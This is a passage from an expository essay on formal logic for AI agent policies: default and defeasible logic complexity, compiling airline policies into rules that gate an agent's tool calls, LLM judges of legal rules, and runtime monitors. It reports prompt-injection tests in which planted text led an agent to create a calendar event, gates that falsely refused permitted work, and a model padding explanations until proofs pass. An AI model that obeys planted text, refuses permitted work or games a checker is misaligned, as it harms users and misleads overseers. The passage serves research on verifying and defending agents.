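The extra difficulty comes from combining two searches. To show that a refund is in some extension, a program can guess which defaults apply and then rebuild the extension step by step. Each step requires checking whether a sentence follows classically from others, which is already hard. To show that a refund is *not* in every extension, the program does the same for an extension that lacks the refund. As far as anyone knows, these problems take exponential time in the worst case, and most researchers believe they are harder than classical propositional reasoning.

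The number of extensions makes this more concrete. Suppose the airline has conflicting evidence on ten separate matters, with a pair of defaults for each:

- nothing : pᵢ / pᵢ
- nothing : not pᵢ / not pᵢ

For example, p₁ might be that the customer boarded, which the gate scanner supports and the crew's count opposes. An extension can't contain both members of a pair, and it can't omit both, because one of the defaults would then still apply. So each extension contains exactly one member of each of the ten pairs. The choices are independent, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 extensions. With thirty pairs there would be more than a billion.

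These figures can be misleading, because if the ten matters are unrelated, a well-designed program will check only those that bear on the refund. Theories are difficult when later conclusions depend on combinations of earlier choices, as in the examples of Beyersdorff and colleagues.

Priorities can settle conflicts between defaults in advance, but *Complexity of Prioritized Default Logics* (Rintanen 2011) finds that their general benefit is limited. In our example, ranking one default above the other in all ten pairs leaves a single extension, and ranking them in nine pairs leaves two. In two of the three prioritized logics Rintanen studied, the problems are guaranteed to become one level easier only if the priorities put all the defaults in a single order. In his own logic, which compares whole extensions, even a complete ranking doesn't make the general problem easier. An airline that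 ranks r2 above r1 and leaves its other rules unranked therefore can't count on a faster answer.

Restricting the language works better, but some restrictions remove the reason for using defaults. *The Complexity of Reasoning for Fragments of Default Logic* (Beyersdorff, Meier and colleagues, 2008) classifies every fragment that results from limiting the logical connectives. If "and" and "or" are allowed but negation is not, there is always exactly one extension, and finding out what it contains is only as hard as classical propositional reasoning. But without negation, no fact can contradict a justification, so the airline's agent would go on paying customers who have flown.

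### What defeasible logic gains and gives up

Defeasible logic keeps negation and requires far less computation. Michael Maher, one of its developers, proved in 2001 that a program can compute every conclusion of a propositional theory in time proportional to the theory's length. When the program finds that a sentence is provable, it deletes that sentence from the premises of the rules that use it, and when it finds that a sentence is not provable, it deletes the rules that use it. It deletes each occurrence at most once and never considers combinations of choices. Given ten unranked pairs like those above, it produces twenty tags of the form −∂, whereas default logic has 1,024 extensions.

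The saving comes mainly from giving up both "or" and reasoning by cases. The premises and conclusions of rules can only be atomic sentences or their negations. The earlier example of the customer whom one record puts on the morning flight and another on the afternoon flight shows what is lost.

Given that she can't have taken both flights, default logic produces two extensions. Both contain "flown", so a sceptical agent concludes it and withholds the refund. In defeasible logic, neither flight is provable if each record supports its own flight and opposes the other. If the only rules for "flown" start from one flight or the other, the proof then contains "−∂ flown", and the agent pays her a refund under r1 even though she has flown according to both records.

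The airline can fix this by adding rules that go directly from each record to "flown", but it has to think of them. For tool-call rules that must produce an answer before each action, I expect the speed to be worth this extra work in most cases, since developers can look for such gaps before the agent goes into use. The trade-off would be less attractive for legal reasoning, where arguments by cases are common.

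### Defaults about everything

All of these procedures are for propositional theories, where each fact is represented by its own letter. In first-order logic, one default can cover all customers. But Beyersdorff and colleagues note in a 2008 paper that the main questions about extensions are *undecidable* in first-order logic, meaning no program can answer all of them correctly with a yes or no.

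That alone wouldn't be a decisive objection, because the same is true of classical first-order logic, which still has a complete proof procedure. If a conclusion follows, it has a proof, and a program that lists all possible proofs will eventually reach it. The program may run forever only when the conclusion doesn't follow.

First-order default logic lacks even this. Suppose somebody had a procedure that would eventually confirm every conclusion of every first-order default theory, and never confirm anything else. Take any sentence B, and consider a theory with no facts and one default:

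nothing : B / B

If B is consistent, the default applies, and the only extension contains B. If B is inconsistent, the default is blocked, and the only extension contains just the logical truths. So B is a conclusion of this theory exactly when B is consistent. We could now run two searches side by side:

1. Look for a classical proof of "not B". This succeeds exactly when B is inconsistent.
2. Use the supposed procedure to confirm that B is a conclusion of the default theory. This succeeds exactly when B is consistent.

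One of the searches must succeed, so together they would determine whether any given first-order sentence is consistent. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this, so the supposed procedure cannot exist. The argument works for both credulous and sceptical reasoning, because the theory has only one extension.

Trying finite interpretations of B wouldn't help in general. One example is the sentence "Every flight has a later flight, no flight is later than itself, and if one flight is later than a second, and the second is later than a third, then the first is later than the third." If there are any flights, this can be true only if there are infinitely many. People can see that it is consistent by thinking of the whole numbers, but no general search can identify all such cases.

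One can recover completeness by relaxing what counts as a proof. Milnikel's *A Sequent Calculus for Skeptical Reasoning in Autoepistemic Logic* presents a calculus for a related logic, in which sentences can refer to what the reasoner believes. The calculus is sound and complete even for infinite propositional theories, but one of its rules can then have infinitely many premises. Nobody could write out a proof with infinitely many premises, so no program could check it. For finite theories, the rule has finitely many premises and the calculus gives a decision procedure.

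The impossibility result shows that no single procedure can confirm every conclusion of every first-order default theory. It doesn't exclude correct proofs of particular conclusions, or a method that is reliable when it gives an answer but sometimes gives none.

An airline can usually avoid the problem. Its database contains a finite number of bookings, so it can replace "every booking" with a list of them and return to propositional logic. This can take a lot of computation, because a rule that compares three bookings has a billion instances if there are a thousand bookings (1,000³). But r1 and r2 concern one booking at a time, and the agent only needs the instances for the customer it is serving.

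The result also gives little support to the sceptics in the previous section. They argued that nobody can tell whether the airline's ten conditions are enough, and this would be just as true if every question about those conditions were easy to decide.

### Defining the logic inside classical logic

Another way to get checkable proofs is to define each logic within *higher-order logic*, which can express claims about properties and sets as well as individual things, and then prove classical theorems about that logic. This avoids building a new proof system for each logic, and should appeal to defenders of classical logic. Christoph Benzmüller, Xavier Parent and Leendert van der Torre developed this approach into LogiKEy, a method for legal and ethical reasoning. It works with Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant in which people and automatic tools construct proofs and a small trusted core checks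 them.

The basic method treats a sentence as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. "A and B" is the set of worlds where both A and B are true. "It is obligatory that A" is the set of worlds for which A is true in every acceptable alternative. "It is permitted that A" means that "not A" isn't obligatory, so A is true in at least one acceptable alternative. In a standard deontic logic called KD, every world has at least one acceptable alternative.

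We can now prove that whatever is obligatory is permitted. Suppose that a refund is obligatory in world *w*. Then every acceptable alternative to *w* contains a refund. Since there is at least one such alternative, some acceptable alternative contains a refund, which means that a refund is permitted in *w*. This is an ordinary classical argument about worlds, even though its subject is obligation.

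The method also works for conditional obligations that have exceptions. A logic called DDLE ranks worlds from best to worst, and "if A, then B is obligatory" means that B is true in all the best A-worlds. "If A, normally B" is defined in nearly the same way. A refund can be obligatory given "asked" but not given "asked and flown", because the best worlds for the two conditions may differ. Isabelle users can prove that the second obligation doesn't follow from the first by giving a counterexample, and a tool called Nitpick searches for counterexamples automatically.

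Weakening thus fails inside the defined logic but holds in the classical logic used to define it, so both sides of the earlier dispute can describe the result in their own terms. The limits on search still apply. Isabelle's automatic tools can fail to prove a true statement, so their failure is no evidence that a statement is false.

In *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026) used LogiKEy to let language models reason in different logics. For each case, a model received a premise, a hypothesis and an English explanation meant to connect them. The model translated all three into a formal language, and Isabelle checked whether the hypothesis followed. If the proof failed, the model received the failed step and revised the explanation, for up to three rounds. The researchers tested 103 cases, 47 of which had patterns typical of bioethical argument.

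The study compared KD, DDLE, a more elaborate conditional logic and first-order logic, using GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V1. GPT-4o with KD did best, reaching a valid explanation in 80 of the 103 cases (77.67%). Both models performed poorly with first-order logic overall, although it led to fewer syntax errors and did best on commonsense reasoning. KD and the conditional logics did better on default reasoning, questions of obligation and permission, and bioethics. Both language models were old by the time the study appeared, so the differences between logics are more informative than the success rates.

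The best result came from KD, a monotonic logic in which any exceptions had to be stated, so it is not evidence for non-monotonic logic. If anything, it favours stating the circumstances and keeping classical methods, but the evidence is weak because the study did not test the main alternatives, default logic and formal argumentation.

The content of the revisions also matters. In one case, a patient refuses a simple life-saving treatment while severely confused by a fever. In the explanation, his confusion undercuts the reason to respect his refusal, so the reason to treat him remains. When the proof failed in KD, GPT-4o's proposed revision added that one ought to treat him if the life-saving benefit is the main consideration and the reason against treatment is undercut. This fills the gap, but it comes close to stating the desired conclusion as a premise. With first-order logic, the proposed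 revision was instead that the refusal is normally a reason not to treat, unless the patient lacks mental competence.

Isabelle can verify that the hypothesis follows from a revised explanation, but not that the added sentence is true or reflects what the original explanation meant. If a model may keep adding sentences until the proof succeeds, it can easily produce a valid proof that rests on false or unintended assumptions.

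## Whether written rules survive translation into logic

The procedures in the previous section all start from rules already written in a formal notation, but airlines write their policies in English. An airline can translate its policy into such a notation and have a program apply it, but the translation may lose assumptions that the policy's writers left unstated. Or it can give the English text to a language model to judge each case, but the model may make errors that follow no stated rule.

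In 1986, a group that included Sergot, Sadri and Kowalski turned the British Nationality Act 1981 into a logic program, as *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) recounts. The program treated any condition it failed to prove as false, which is one of the simplest kinds of default. Experts had to translate the Act by hand, whereas policy compilers now use a language model for this work.

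### How a sentence becomes a rule

The compiler NOMOS, which came up earlier for its authentication rule, shows in unusual detail what can go wrong. Yu and colleagues work for a company, Corners, that has not released the implementation, but they print every rule they enforced. The compiler works in four steps:

1. A program splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model proposes rules for each clause, and does so five times.
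3. A program compares each candidate with the list of the agent's tools, repairs or rejects the defective ones, and keeps those that a majority of the five attempts produced.
4. A program writes the remaining rules to a file, each with the sentence it came from.

The language model must choose conditions from a list that people prepare in advance. For each condition, such as "the cabin is basic economy", they also write a small program to evaluate it. In an earlier version without the list, some rules were reversed and blocked the case that the policy permitted. The list stopped these errors, but it also means that a clause can only be translated using conditions that people had already thought to include.

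Even a good translation can say more than the sentence did. The benchmark's airline policy says that a flight "can be cancelled if any of the following is true", and lists four grounds, such as a booking less than 24 hours old. The compiled rule blocks a cancellation when none of the grounds holds. Yu and colleagues call this the contrapositive of the clause, but it isn't. Write G for "one of the grounds holds" and C for "the flight can be cancelled":

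- The clause: if G, then C.
- Its contrapositive: if not C, then not G.
- The compiled rule: if not G, then not C.

An airline that writes "you can cancel if" almost certainly means "only if", so the compiled rule correctly uses "only if". But that reading depends on how people write policies, and it can't be proved from the clause alone.

### Errors that show in the rule itself

The third step showed that many candidates could not work. The counts below come from the airline and retail policies in *τ²-Bench*.

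| Defect | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tools that could lift the block | 0 | 4 |
| The rule demands the customer's approval for mere lookups | 5 | 0 |
| The condition reads information that the tool does not take | 8 | 1 |
| Nothing in the system can ever satisfy the condition | 5 | 0 |
| The rule covers "every tool" and nobody can narrow it | 11 | 2 |
| Total | 29 of 79 (36.7%) | 7 of 53 (13.2%) |

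The authentication rule in the top row also blocked the two tools that perform authentication. The repair exempted those two tools and left the rest of the rule unchanged. A human reader of the policy would never have needed the repair, because everyone knows that a requirement to authenticate first does not apply to authenticating. That exception was implicit in the written policy, and the literal translation dropped it.

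The model read each clause five times, so 42 of the 79 airline candidates and 45 of the 53 retail candidates were duplicates. The compiler rejected another 27 airline candidates and 3 retail candidates, which left 10 enforced rules for airline and 5 for retail.

To measure the effect of the checks, Yu and colleagues compiled a separate pool of candidates with every check switched off. Of the resulting rules, 8 of the 14 for airline and 3 of the 5 for retail could never have worked. Checking was still necessary with a stronger model. When a frontier model compiled the airline policy, one of its rules required authentication, but the system had no tool for authenticating anyone. That rule covered all 14 tools and would have refused every call.

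These checks take milliseconds, but they examine one rule at a time. Two rules can each pass and still deadlock if each blocks the tool that would lift the other's block.

### Errors in rules that look fine

A rule can pass all these checks and still forbid what the policy allows. The telecom rule that blocked legitimate payment requests did so, and only the replay of recorded conversations exposed the error. The replay takes runs in which an agent without any rules completed its task, and counts how many of the agent's calls each rule would have refused. The model had applied the telecom rule's condition to two tools. For the other tool, which resumes a customer's line, the condition would have refused none of 44 calls. So the condition was sound, but the model should not have applied it to payment requests.

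The replay flags a rule only if it would have refused at least 90% of a tool's calls. No airline or retail rule reached that level, though one airline rule came close, with 5 refusals in 6 calls. A rule that is wrong in a third of cases would therefore pass, and the replay does not assess rules for tools that no recorded agent used successfully.

One airline rule passed every check but was still wrong. The policy forbids changes to basic economy flights, but its clause on cabins lets these customers change cabin on the same flights. The agent uses a single tool for both kinds of change, and the compiled rule blocks that tool for every basic economy booking. In a sample of refusals that Yu and colleagues examined, this rule caused 15, all in response to attempts to change only the cabin. They classify four as plainly false refusals. The other 11 calls may have broken another part of the policy,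 for example because of how the agent had presented the price.

The clause on cabins is an exception to the clause on flights. A defeasible deontic logic could represent it as a permission that overrides the prohibition. NOMOS has only rules that block, so a permission can take effect only if somebody builds it into the condition of the rule it limits. The compiler processes each clause separately, so the need to do this is easy to miss.

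The policy requires the agent to list the details of an action and get an explicit "yes" before changing the database, but it doesn't specify whether one "yes" covers all the changes the agent has just announced or only the next one. The gate, the program that applies the compiled rules, accepts each "yes" for one attempt. In one conversation the customer agreed to a booking, the booking failed because of a formatting error, and the agent tried again. The gate blocked the second attempt, and the agent apologised and handed the customer over to a human. Yu and colleagues defend this by arguing that an agent retrying by itself can drift away from what the customer approved. Their rule is reasonable, but they added it themselves, since the policy's wording doesn't cover failed attempts. The gate also doesn't enforce the requirement to list the details, because no program in it can tell whether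 the agent has done so.

Translations can also be too lenient. For tests of attempts to hijack an agent through text planted in a document, the researchers wrote a travel assistant policy that allowed only calendar events whose title and participants the user had requested. The compiled rule required only that the user had asked for some change. One user had asked for an email, so the gate let the agent create a calendar event that the planted text called for. In another compilation of the same policy, the same model produced the stricter rule, which would have blocked the event. The meaning of the compiled rule thus depended partly on chance, even with five attempts and a vote.

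Repairs can also change a rule's meaning. For an agent working in the messaging program Slack, the compiler had attached a condition about recipients to tools that have no field called "recipient", so the rule never applied. The automatic repair substituted a broader condition, that the user must have named whatever channel, person or address the agent writes to. Successful attacks fell from 15 of 105 to none, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 57.1% to 14.3%, compared with 90.5% without any gate. People routinely ask such an agent to read something and act on what it finds, without naming the target themselves.

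### What the rules did to the agent's behaviour

Violations also fell in retail, as they had for the airline, though from a lower starting point. Yu and colleagues measured both declines with a separate set of rules they had written by hand.

| | Calls that changed the database | Calls that broke the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Airline, no gate | 353 | 234 (66.3%) |
| Airline, with gate | 116 | 3 (2.6%) |
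| Retail, no gate | 611 | 188 (30.8%) |
| Retail, with gate | 582 | 40 (6.9%) |

The airline figures are less impressive than they look, because the agent made only a third as many changes. The gate refused 226 attempts. The agent's success rate rose from 39.2% to 47.6% of runs, which could be due to chance, although the share of tasks it got right two, three or four times in a row rose by more than chance would explain. But doing nothing is often the right answer in these tasks. With the same rules and another model, Llama-3.3-70B, success rose from 22.8% to 46.8% of 250 runs, but the agent made just 28 changes in total. It therefore changed nothing in the database in at least 89 of the 117 successful runs, and would also have passed those with a gate that refused every change.

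The retail result is better evidence. The agent made nearly as many changes as before and succeeded about as often, while the number of violations fell from 188 to 40. On the more lenient reading of the confirmation clause, the violation rate fell from 13.6% to 5.3%. Of the 40 remaining violations, 21 involved two clauses for which the compiler had produced no rule. One limits where a refund may go, and the other forbids exchanging an item for itself. Four of the retail policy's twelve sections yielded no candidate rules.

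### How often translations keep their meaning

NOMOS doesn't give an overall rate of faithful translation. The figure people are likely to see comes from *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in agents. The review reports that only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a planning language are semantically correct, and it calls specification the bottleneck of the field.

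This range comes from the scores of two models on a single benchmark, Planetarium. The benchmark asks a model to turn an English description into a problem in PDDL, a language that planning programs read. A checker then determines whether the result is equivalent to the correct answer. Without worked examples, GPT-4o wrote 96.1% of the problems in valid PDDL and got 24.8% of them right. The best model trained specifically for the task got 34.2% right.

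These numbers don't transfer to refund rules, because GPT-4o is an old model and a PDDL problem describes some objects, a starting state and a goal, with nothing like "unless she has already flown". Exceptions might make translation harder, while a fixed vocabulary like the one in NOMOS might make it easier. The gap between the two scores still applies. Roughly 71 of every 100 translations were grammatical but wrong, so checking that a rule is well formed gives very little evidence that its meaning is correct.

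Dantas and colleagues describe the same gap for temporal logic, which expresses requirements about the order of events, such as authentication before access. The leading models write well-formed formulas more than 90% of the time. Some systems ask the user about ambiguous requirements, and others break a long requirement into parts, which reduces errors of meaning. But the review found no study with an error rate below 10% for open-ended tasks. A verifier given a wrong formula can correctly report that it found no violation of that formula. For instance, one could prove that the telecom gate never lets a payment request through while a bill is overdue.

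The review rates the evidence for seven of its nine main claims as Very Low on GRADE, a scale from High to Very Low that originated in medicine. This rating means that further studies are likely to give substantially different figures. No claim is rated High. One person did the original screening, and when three of the review's authors repeated the search in September 2026, they found ten eligible papers that the first search had missed. All three judged that three of the papers on temporal logic did not meet the review's criteria, because those papers translate requirements in general and involve no agent.

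### Letting a model judge each case

If translation is this unreliable, an airline might prefer to skip it and have a language model read the policy and the customer's record, then decide. Simpson and colleagues tested how well models do this when rules have exceptions to their exceptions. Their company, Aethis, sells the alternative, an engine that applies formal rules, and is trialling it on immigration cases in Britain, where solicitors review its output.

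Their benchmark has 225 cases in four groups. Two groups concern requirements for British citizenship, and the strongest models answered all of those correctly. The third concerns an invented law on spacecraft crews, under which an applicant has to show flight readiness as follows:

- A: the applicant needs 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence.
- B: applicants aged 60 or over are exempt from A.
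- C: exemption B does not apply to orbital missions.
- D: anyone with 1,000 flight hours is exempt from A in any case.

In classical logic, the requirement is met when this formula is true:

A or (B and not C) or D

Here are three applicants who qualify, and the number of times out of three that each model said so in March 2026:

| Applicant | Why she qualifies | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
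|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 59, 1,000 hours, no licence | D | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Aged 22, 1,001 hours, no licence, orbital | D | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Aged 60, 999 hours, licence, orbital | A | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The last applicant doesn't need an exemption, since she has the hours and the licence. Opus 4.6 seems to have stopped after finding that her age exemption was void.

Opus 4.6 got 61 of the 68 spacecraft cases right. The researchers ran the other seven ten more times each, and the model failed all 70 times, so taking a vote across repeated runs would not have helped. When they told the model to consider each exemption independently, it wrongly rejected four applicants instead of seven, but it also approved 20 who did not qualify, and its score dropped to 44. The researchers tried only one such prompt in earnest, so another might do better.

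A month later, most of the failures were gone. With the same prompt and under the same model name, Opus 4.6 now got 67 of the 68 cases right. GPT-5.4 had missed 2 of 58 cases about construction insurance in March, and in April it missed none. Sonnet 4.6 got worse on the spacecraft cases, dropping from 62 correct to 60. Simpson and colleagues conclude that a company can't rely on a test of such a model, because its accuracy may change without notice. That is a fair point even when accuracy improves. The April results also mean that the failures of March 2026 were not a fixed limit of language models. The tests don't cover the models of autumn 2026.

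Some of the changes may have come from the testing. The same paper withdraws an earlier finding about GPT-5.4 that could not be reproduced, and corrects a score for GPT-5.3 from 27% to 64% because the test program had cut off some answers and counted them as wrong.

### What a perfect score measures

The engine got all 225 cases right in both March and April. Simpson and colleagues say that this score measures agreement with the rules they had encoded, and that the same rules served as the answer key for the language models. If someone had mistyped the last exemption as 1,100 hours, the engine would still have scored 68 out of 68, and a model that read the statute correctly would have lost marks. The score shows that the engine computes its formulas correctly every time. It does not show whether the formulas match the law, which the paper lists as a separate problem that the engine does not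 solve.

The spacecraft law also suits the engine because all its exceptions are written down. The engine uses one formula that states every exception, as defenders of classical proof recommend. A language model's ability to detect circumstances that nobody listed can't improve its score on such a test.

The researchers created a partly independent answer key by writing 20 harder insurance cases and giving reasons for each expected answer before running the engine. The engine got all 20 right, as did GPT-5.4 with its reasoning set to low. GPT-5.4 at its default setting and Sonnet 4.6 each got 19, and Opus 4.7 got 18. These three runs all missed the same case, in which a builder damages sound property to reach a defect. They treated the claim as covered under a clause that restores cover on large projects, although on the researchers' reading it had already failed an earlier condition. The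 main author, who is not a lawyer, wrote the original insurance cases, and no insurance professional has validated them. It would be good to have one review the wording, since three runs of strong models gave the same answer against the key.

The engine was no longer perfect on LegalBench, a public collection of legal tasks whose answers other people wrote. Because the engine needs typed facts, a language model, Sonnet 4.6, first read each text and filled in the fields, which the engine then combined.

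| | All 949 cases | 99 cases from three chosen tasks | 850 cases from six random tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 with the engine | 900 | 96 | 804 |
| Sonnet 4.6 alone | 871 | 75 | 796 |
| Opus 4.7 alone | 879 | 88 | 791 |

(GPT-5.4 did much worse than either on most of the random tasks, largely because the examples in the prompt led it to answer "yes" to almost everything. On the one task where the researchers removed the examples, it went from 83 right to 143 out of 154.)

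Most of the engine's advantage over Sonnet comes from three tasks that Simpson and colleagues chose because they suited the engine, and whose test cases they had seen while preparing the rules. On the random tasks, the differences are small enough to be due to chance. The pattern is still plausible, because one of the chosen tasks, recognising hearsay, depends on several separate conditions, such as whether someone made the statement outside court. A model that judges each condition separately and leaves a program to combine the results has fewer chances to make a mistake. The random tasks mostly ask a single question about a clause, so there is little to combine. On both kinds of task, the model still judges whether the text meets each condition.

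### A model in place of the gate

NOMOS offers a more direct comparison, since Yu and colleagues also built a version in which a language model reads the conversation and approves or refuses each change to the airline's database. The agent completed 47.2% of its runs with this verifier and 47.6% with the compiled rules. It got 38% of the tasks right five times in a row with the verifier and 32% with the rules, a difference that could be chance. Translating the policy brought no measurable gain in completed work over having a good model read it, but it did save time. Runs averaged 21 seconds with the rules and 37 with the verifier, which also needed 347 extra model calls. The verifier did clearly worse with a smaller model that a company could run on its own computers, and the agent then got only 16% of the tasks right five times in a row.

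The researchers also asked a frontier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to judge a sample of 159 calls against the clauses that their hand-written checker covers. The model and the checker agreed on barely half of them. The researchers then went through the 77 disagreements:

- In 30, the model had got facts wrong that the record settled. It declared four bookings made 23 hours earlier too old for the 24-hour rule, and it refused seven cabin changes because of flights that might already have departed, when all of them were still in the future.
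- In 43, the two had read the confirmation clause differently, and neither reading was clearly wrong.
- In 3, the checker had missed a violation.
- One disagreement stayed unresolved.

The sample contained a disproportionate number of violations, so these counts don't give an error rate for ordinary traffic. They do suggest that a model doing this work makes some simple mistakes about dates, which a compiled rule would not make if the record were correct. Newer models may make fewer of them. As with the engine, the people who ran the comparison had built the formal alternative.

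### Which errors anyone would notice

A compiled rule makes the same mistake every time its condition comes up, which is bad for the customers affected but makes the mistake easier to find. All 15 refused cabin changes came from one line in a file, written next to the sentence it translates, and changing that line would correct every future case. When Opus 4.6 turned away the 59-year-old pilot, there was no such line to change, and the prompt meant to correct the mistake caused 20 new ones. A month later the mistake had mostly disappeared, and nobody outside Anthropic could explain why.

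How easily an airline notices a faulty rule also depends on whether the rule is too strict or too lenient. A rule that is too strict leaves refusals in the log and annoys customers, who may complain. If a rule is too lenient or missing, the call goes through, as it would without a gate, and the log shows nothing unusual. A language model that wrongly approves a refund leaves just as little evidence of the error, though it may give a plausible explanation.

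Neither approach does much about the stale booking record. The policy doesn't mention the airport link, so even the most faithful translation will omit it. A model that judges each case can rely only on the record unless the customer mentions her flight.

Checking one translation against another is a weak test when both come from people who read the policy the same way. Yu and colleagues compared their compiled airline rules with the 16 they had written by hand. All 228 refusals counted as correct under the hand-written rules, including the false ones about cabins, because both sets treated a change of cabin as a change of flight. The researchers discovered the false refusals when Sonnet 4.5, despite its trouble with dates, read the full policy and flagged them. Its review also led them to two retail clauses, on refunds and exchanges, that the hand-written rules had not covered properly.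 Adding those clauses to the checker raised the measured violation rate under the retail gate from 3.3% to 6.9%.

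## What a proof about an agent's rules guarantees once the agent acts

Suppose the airline's policy has survived translation into logic, and a program has proved that the compiled rules never let the agent refund a flown ticket. The agent then starts work with a booking record that may be stale and customers who may not be who they claim to be. What the proof is worth at that point depends on a condition that nearly every verification result contains:

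*If assumptions A about the environment hold, the agent satisfies G.*

The guarantee, G, could be, for example, that no customer who has flown gets a refund. The assumptions, A, include the background circumstances, such as "the link is up" in the designer's proof about the refund machine. If the link later fails, the theorem is still true but no longer applies to the agent. Smith and Fetzer complained about this gap between model and world.

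*Verified Synthesis of Knowledge-Based Programs in Finite Synchronous Environments* (Gammie, 2026) gives a small example of how much a short program can depend on A. A robot starts at 0 on a number line and wants to stop in a goal region between 2 and 4. At each moment the environment either pushes it one step to the right or leaves it in place. Its sensor gives its position with an error of at most one, and its only action is to halt. A simple way to implement the instruction "halt when you know you are in the goal region" is to halt when the sensor reads at least 3.

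The proof first shows that the robot never halts too early, because a sensor reading of at least 3 means that it is at position 2 or beyond. It then shows that the robot never halts too late, because the sensor must read at least 3 at position 4 and the robot cannot jump over 4.

Both steps use A. If the sensor can be wrong by two, the robot may read 3 at position 1 and halt short of the goal. If the environment can push the robot two steps at once, it may read 2 at position 3, move to 5 and halt there, past the goal. If the environment never pushes the robot, it stays at 0, so the proof guarantees that the robot halts only at the goal, but not that it gets there. Gammie's work produces such implementations automatically, with proofs that Isabelle checks, but a person still has to describe the sensor and the environment.

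### Checking the agent's choices

In *model checking*, a program proves such theorems by exploring every state a system can reach. Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and their colleagues apply it to agents whose code contains explicit beliefs, goals and plans. Their model checker runs the agent's code on every sequence of inputs that A allows and reports any sequence that breaks the property.

To see what this can find, suppose the airline had written its agent in such a language and wanted to prove that the agent never pays a customer whom it believes to have flown. The model checker might report this sequence:

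1. The customer asks in time. The agent believes she has not flown, and forms the intention to refund her.
2. Boarding data arrive, and the agent now believes that she has flown.
3. The agent carries out its intention and pays her.

The error occurs because the agent consulted r1 and r2 too early. Both are correct, so nobody would find the error by reading them. If the programmer makes the agent check its beliefs again just before paying, the model checker can confirm that no sequence of inputs leads to the bad payment.

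Dennis, Fisher and colleagues have proved properties of this kind about programs for several vehicles. One program controls a car joining a platoon, a convoy of vehicles that each automatically follow the one in front. They proved that the car doesn't change lane to join until it believes that the leader has agreed. Another controls an unmanned aircraft that uses a ranked list of ethical concerns when its ordinary plans don't cover the situation. A planner proposes options and labels each with the concerns it would violate, such as harm to people or damage to property. The researchers proved that the aircraft always picks one of the least bad options under the ranking.

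These theorems describe what an agent does given what it believes. This restriction is deliberate. Proving that an aircraft never chooses a course it believes will lead to a collision takes far fewer assumptions than proving that it never hits anything, which would require assumptions about radar, weather and other pilots. The narrower proof also covers the part that the programmers control. But it doesn't show that the agent's beliefs and labels are correct. If the planner labels a field as empty on the day a school is using it, the aircraft may land among the children even though it correctly chose the best option on its list.

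The same is true of the airline's corrected program. If the record is stale, the agent believes that the customer hasn't flown and pays her, and the proved property still holds. The method also requires beliefs that a program can list. Like Rosenschein and Kaelbling's method, it therefore suits the gate around a language model better than the model itself.

### From a model to a monitor

If a guarantee depends on A, one remedy is to check A while the agent runs. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) describes a way to derive this check from the proof. The paper covers *cyber-physical systems*, in which a program controls something physical, and uses a water tank as its example.

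The tank holds at most *m* litres and currently holds *x*. At least once every *ε* seconds, the controller reads the level and picks a flow *f* in litres per second, positive for filling and negative for draining. The model lets it choose any flow that satisfies

−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε

The upper limit is the fastest flow that cannot overfill the tank before the controller's next turn. If a 100-litre tank holds 94 litres and the controller acts every 10 seconds, the limit is 0.6 litres per second, which would bring the level to exactly 100 by the next turn. Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the level starts between 0 and *m*, it stays in that range.

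*Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) gives the general form of such theorems as A → [α\*]S. Here α is one round of the model, in which the controller chooses an action and the water level changes, and [α\*]S means that S holds after any number of rounds. Both A and α can contain assumptions. The assumption about the starting level is in A, while the assumption that water enters and leaves only through the valves is in α, where it is easier to overlook.

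The monitor comes from α, in four steps:

1. Prove that the model is safe.
2. Take a single round, α, and two sets of values, one from before the round and one observed after it.
3. Write down the condition that some run of α leads from the old values to the new ones.
4. Use the proof rules of the logic to turn this condition into plain arithmetic, which a program can evaluate in an instant.

For the tank, a round passes the test if the flow is within the limits above, the elapsed time *t* is at most *ε*, and the new level equals *x* + *f·t* and is not negative. If every round passes, each matches some run of α, so the whole history matches a run of α\*, and the theorem covers every such run.

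Suppose the level is 94 and the controller proposes a flow of 0.9. The flow is over the limit, so the monitor rejects it before a valve moves and substitutes a *fallback*, an action already shown to be safe in the model, such as draining the tank. The controller needs no proof and could be a neural network, because the monitor checks only its choices.

Now suppose the controller chooses 0.3, which is allowed. Ten seconds later the level should be 97, but the sensor reads 98.5. No run of the model produces this reading, so the monitor fires. The cause may be rain falling into the tank, which the model doesn't include. The monitor can't identify the cause, but it can detect that the theorem no longer applies.

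After that, safety depends on how wrong the model is. Draining at one litre per second copes with light rain but not with a burst water main. The delay between readings also matters. If the controller had chosen the full 0.6, the same rain would have raised the level to 101.5 before the next reading. Mitsch and Platzer therefore guarantee the fallback only if the real system's deviation from the model is bounded, and the design has to leave enough margin for that deviation. They write that "safety guarantees are impossible" if the real system might be arbitrarily far from the model.

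The monitor also depends on its sensor. An exact test of the new level would fire at every small measurement error, so the 2018 paper extends the method to uncertain sensors. If the sensor is stuck at 94 while the tank is filling, the monitor detects the mismatch because the model predicts a change. If the flow is zero, the model also predicts 94, so the monitor can't distinguish a stuck sensor from a working one.

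The airline's stale record is like the stuck sensor at zero flow. Most customers who cancel within hours of booking haven't flown, so the airline expects to see an unused ticket whether or not the link works. The airline could detect a broken link by having the airport send a short message every five minutes, even when nobody has boarded, because a missing message would conflict with a prediction.

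Later, *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) used three theorem provers to extend the proof from a verified model to the program that runs on a robot. The robot's safety then depends on whether the model represents its physical surroundings faithfully, which verified monitors check as the robot drives.

### Recording what could defeat the case

Sensors can't check every assumption. For those they can't check, safety engineers use an *assurance case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptable for a particular use. In Assurance 2.0, a demanding version proposed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, anyone who doubts a step adds the doubt to the written argument as a defeater. The developers must then refute it with further argument or evidence, change the system, or openly accept it as a remaining risk and explain why that risk is small enough.

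Here is how part of the airline's case might look:

| Possible defeater | Answer | Status |
|---|---|---|
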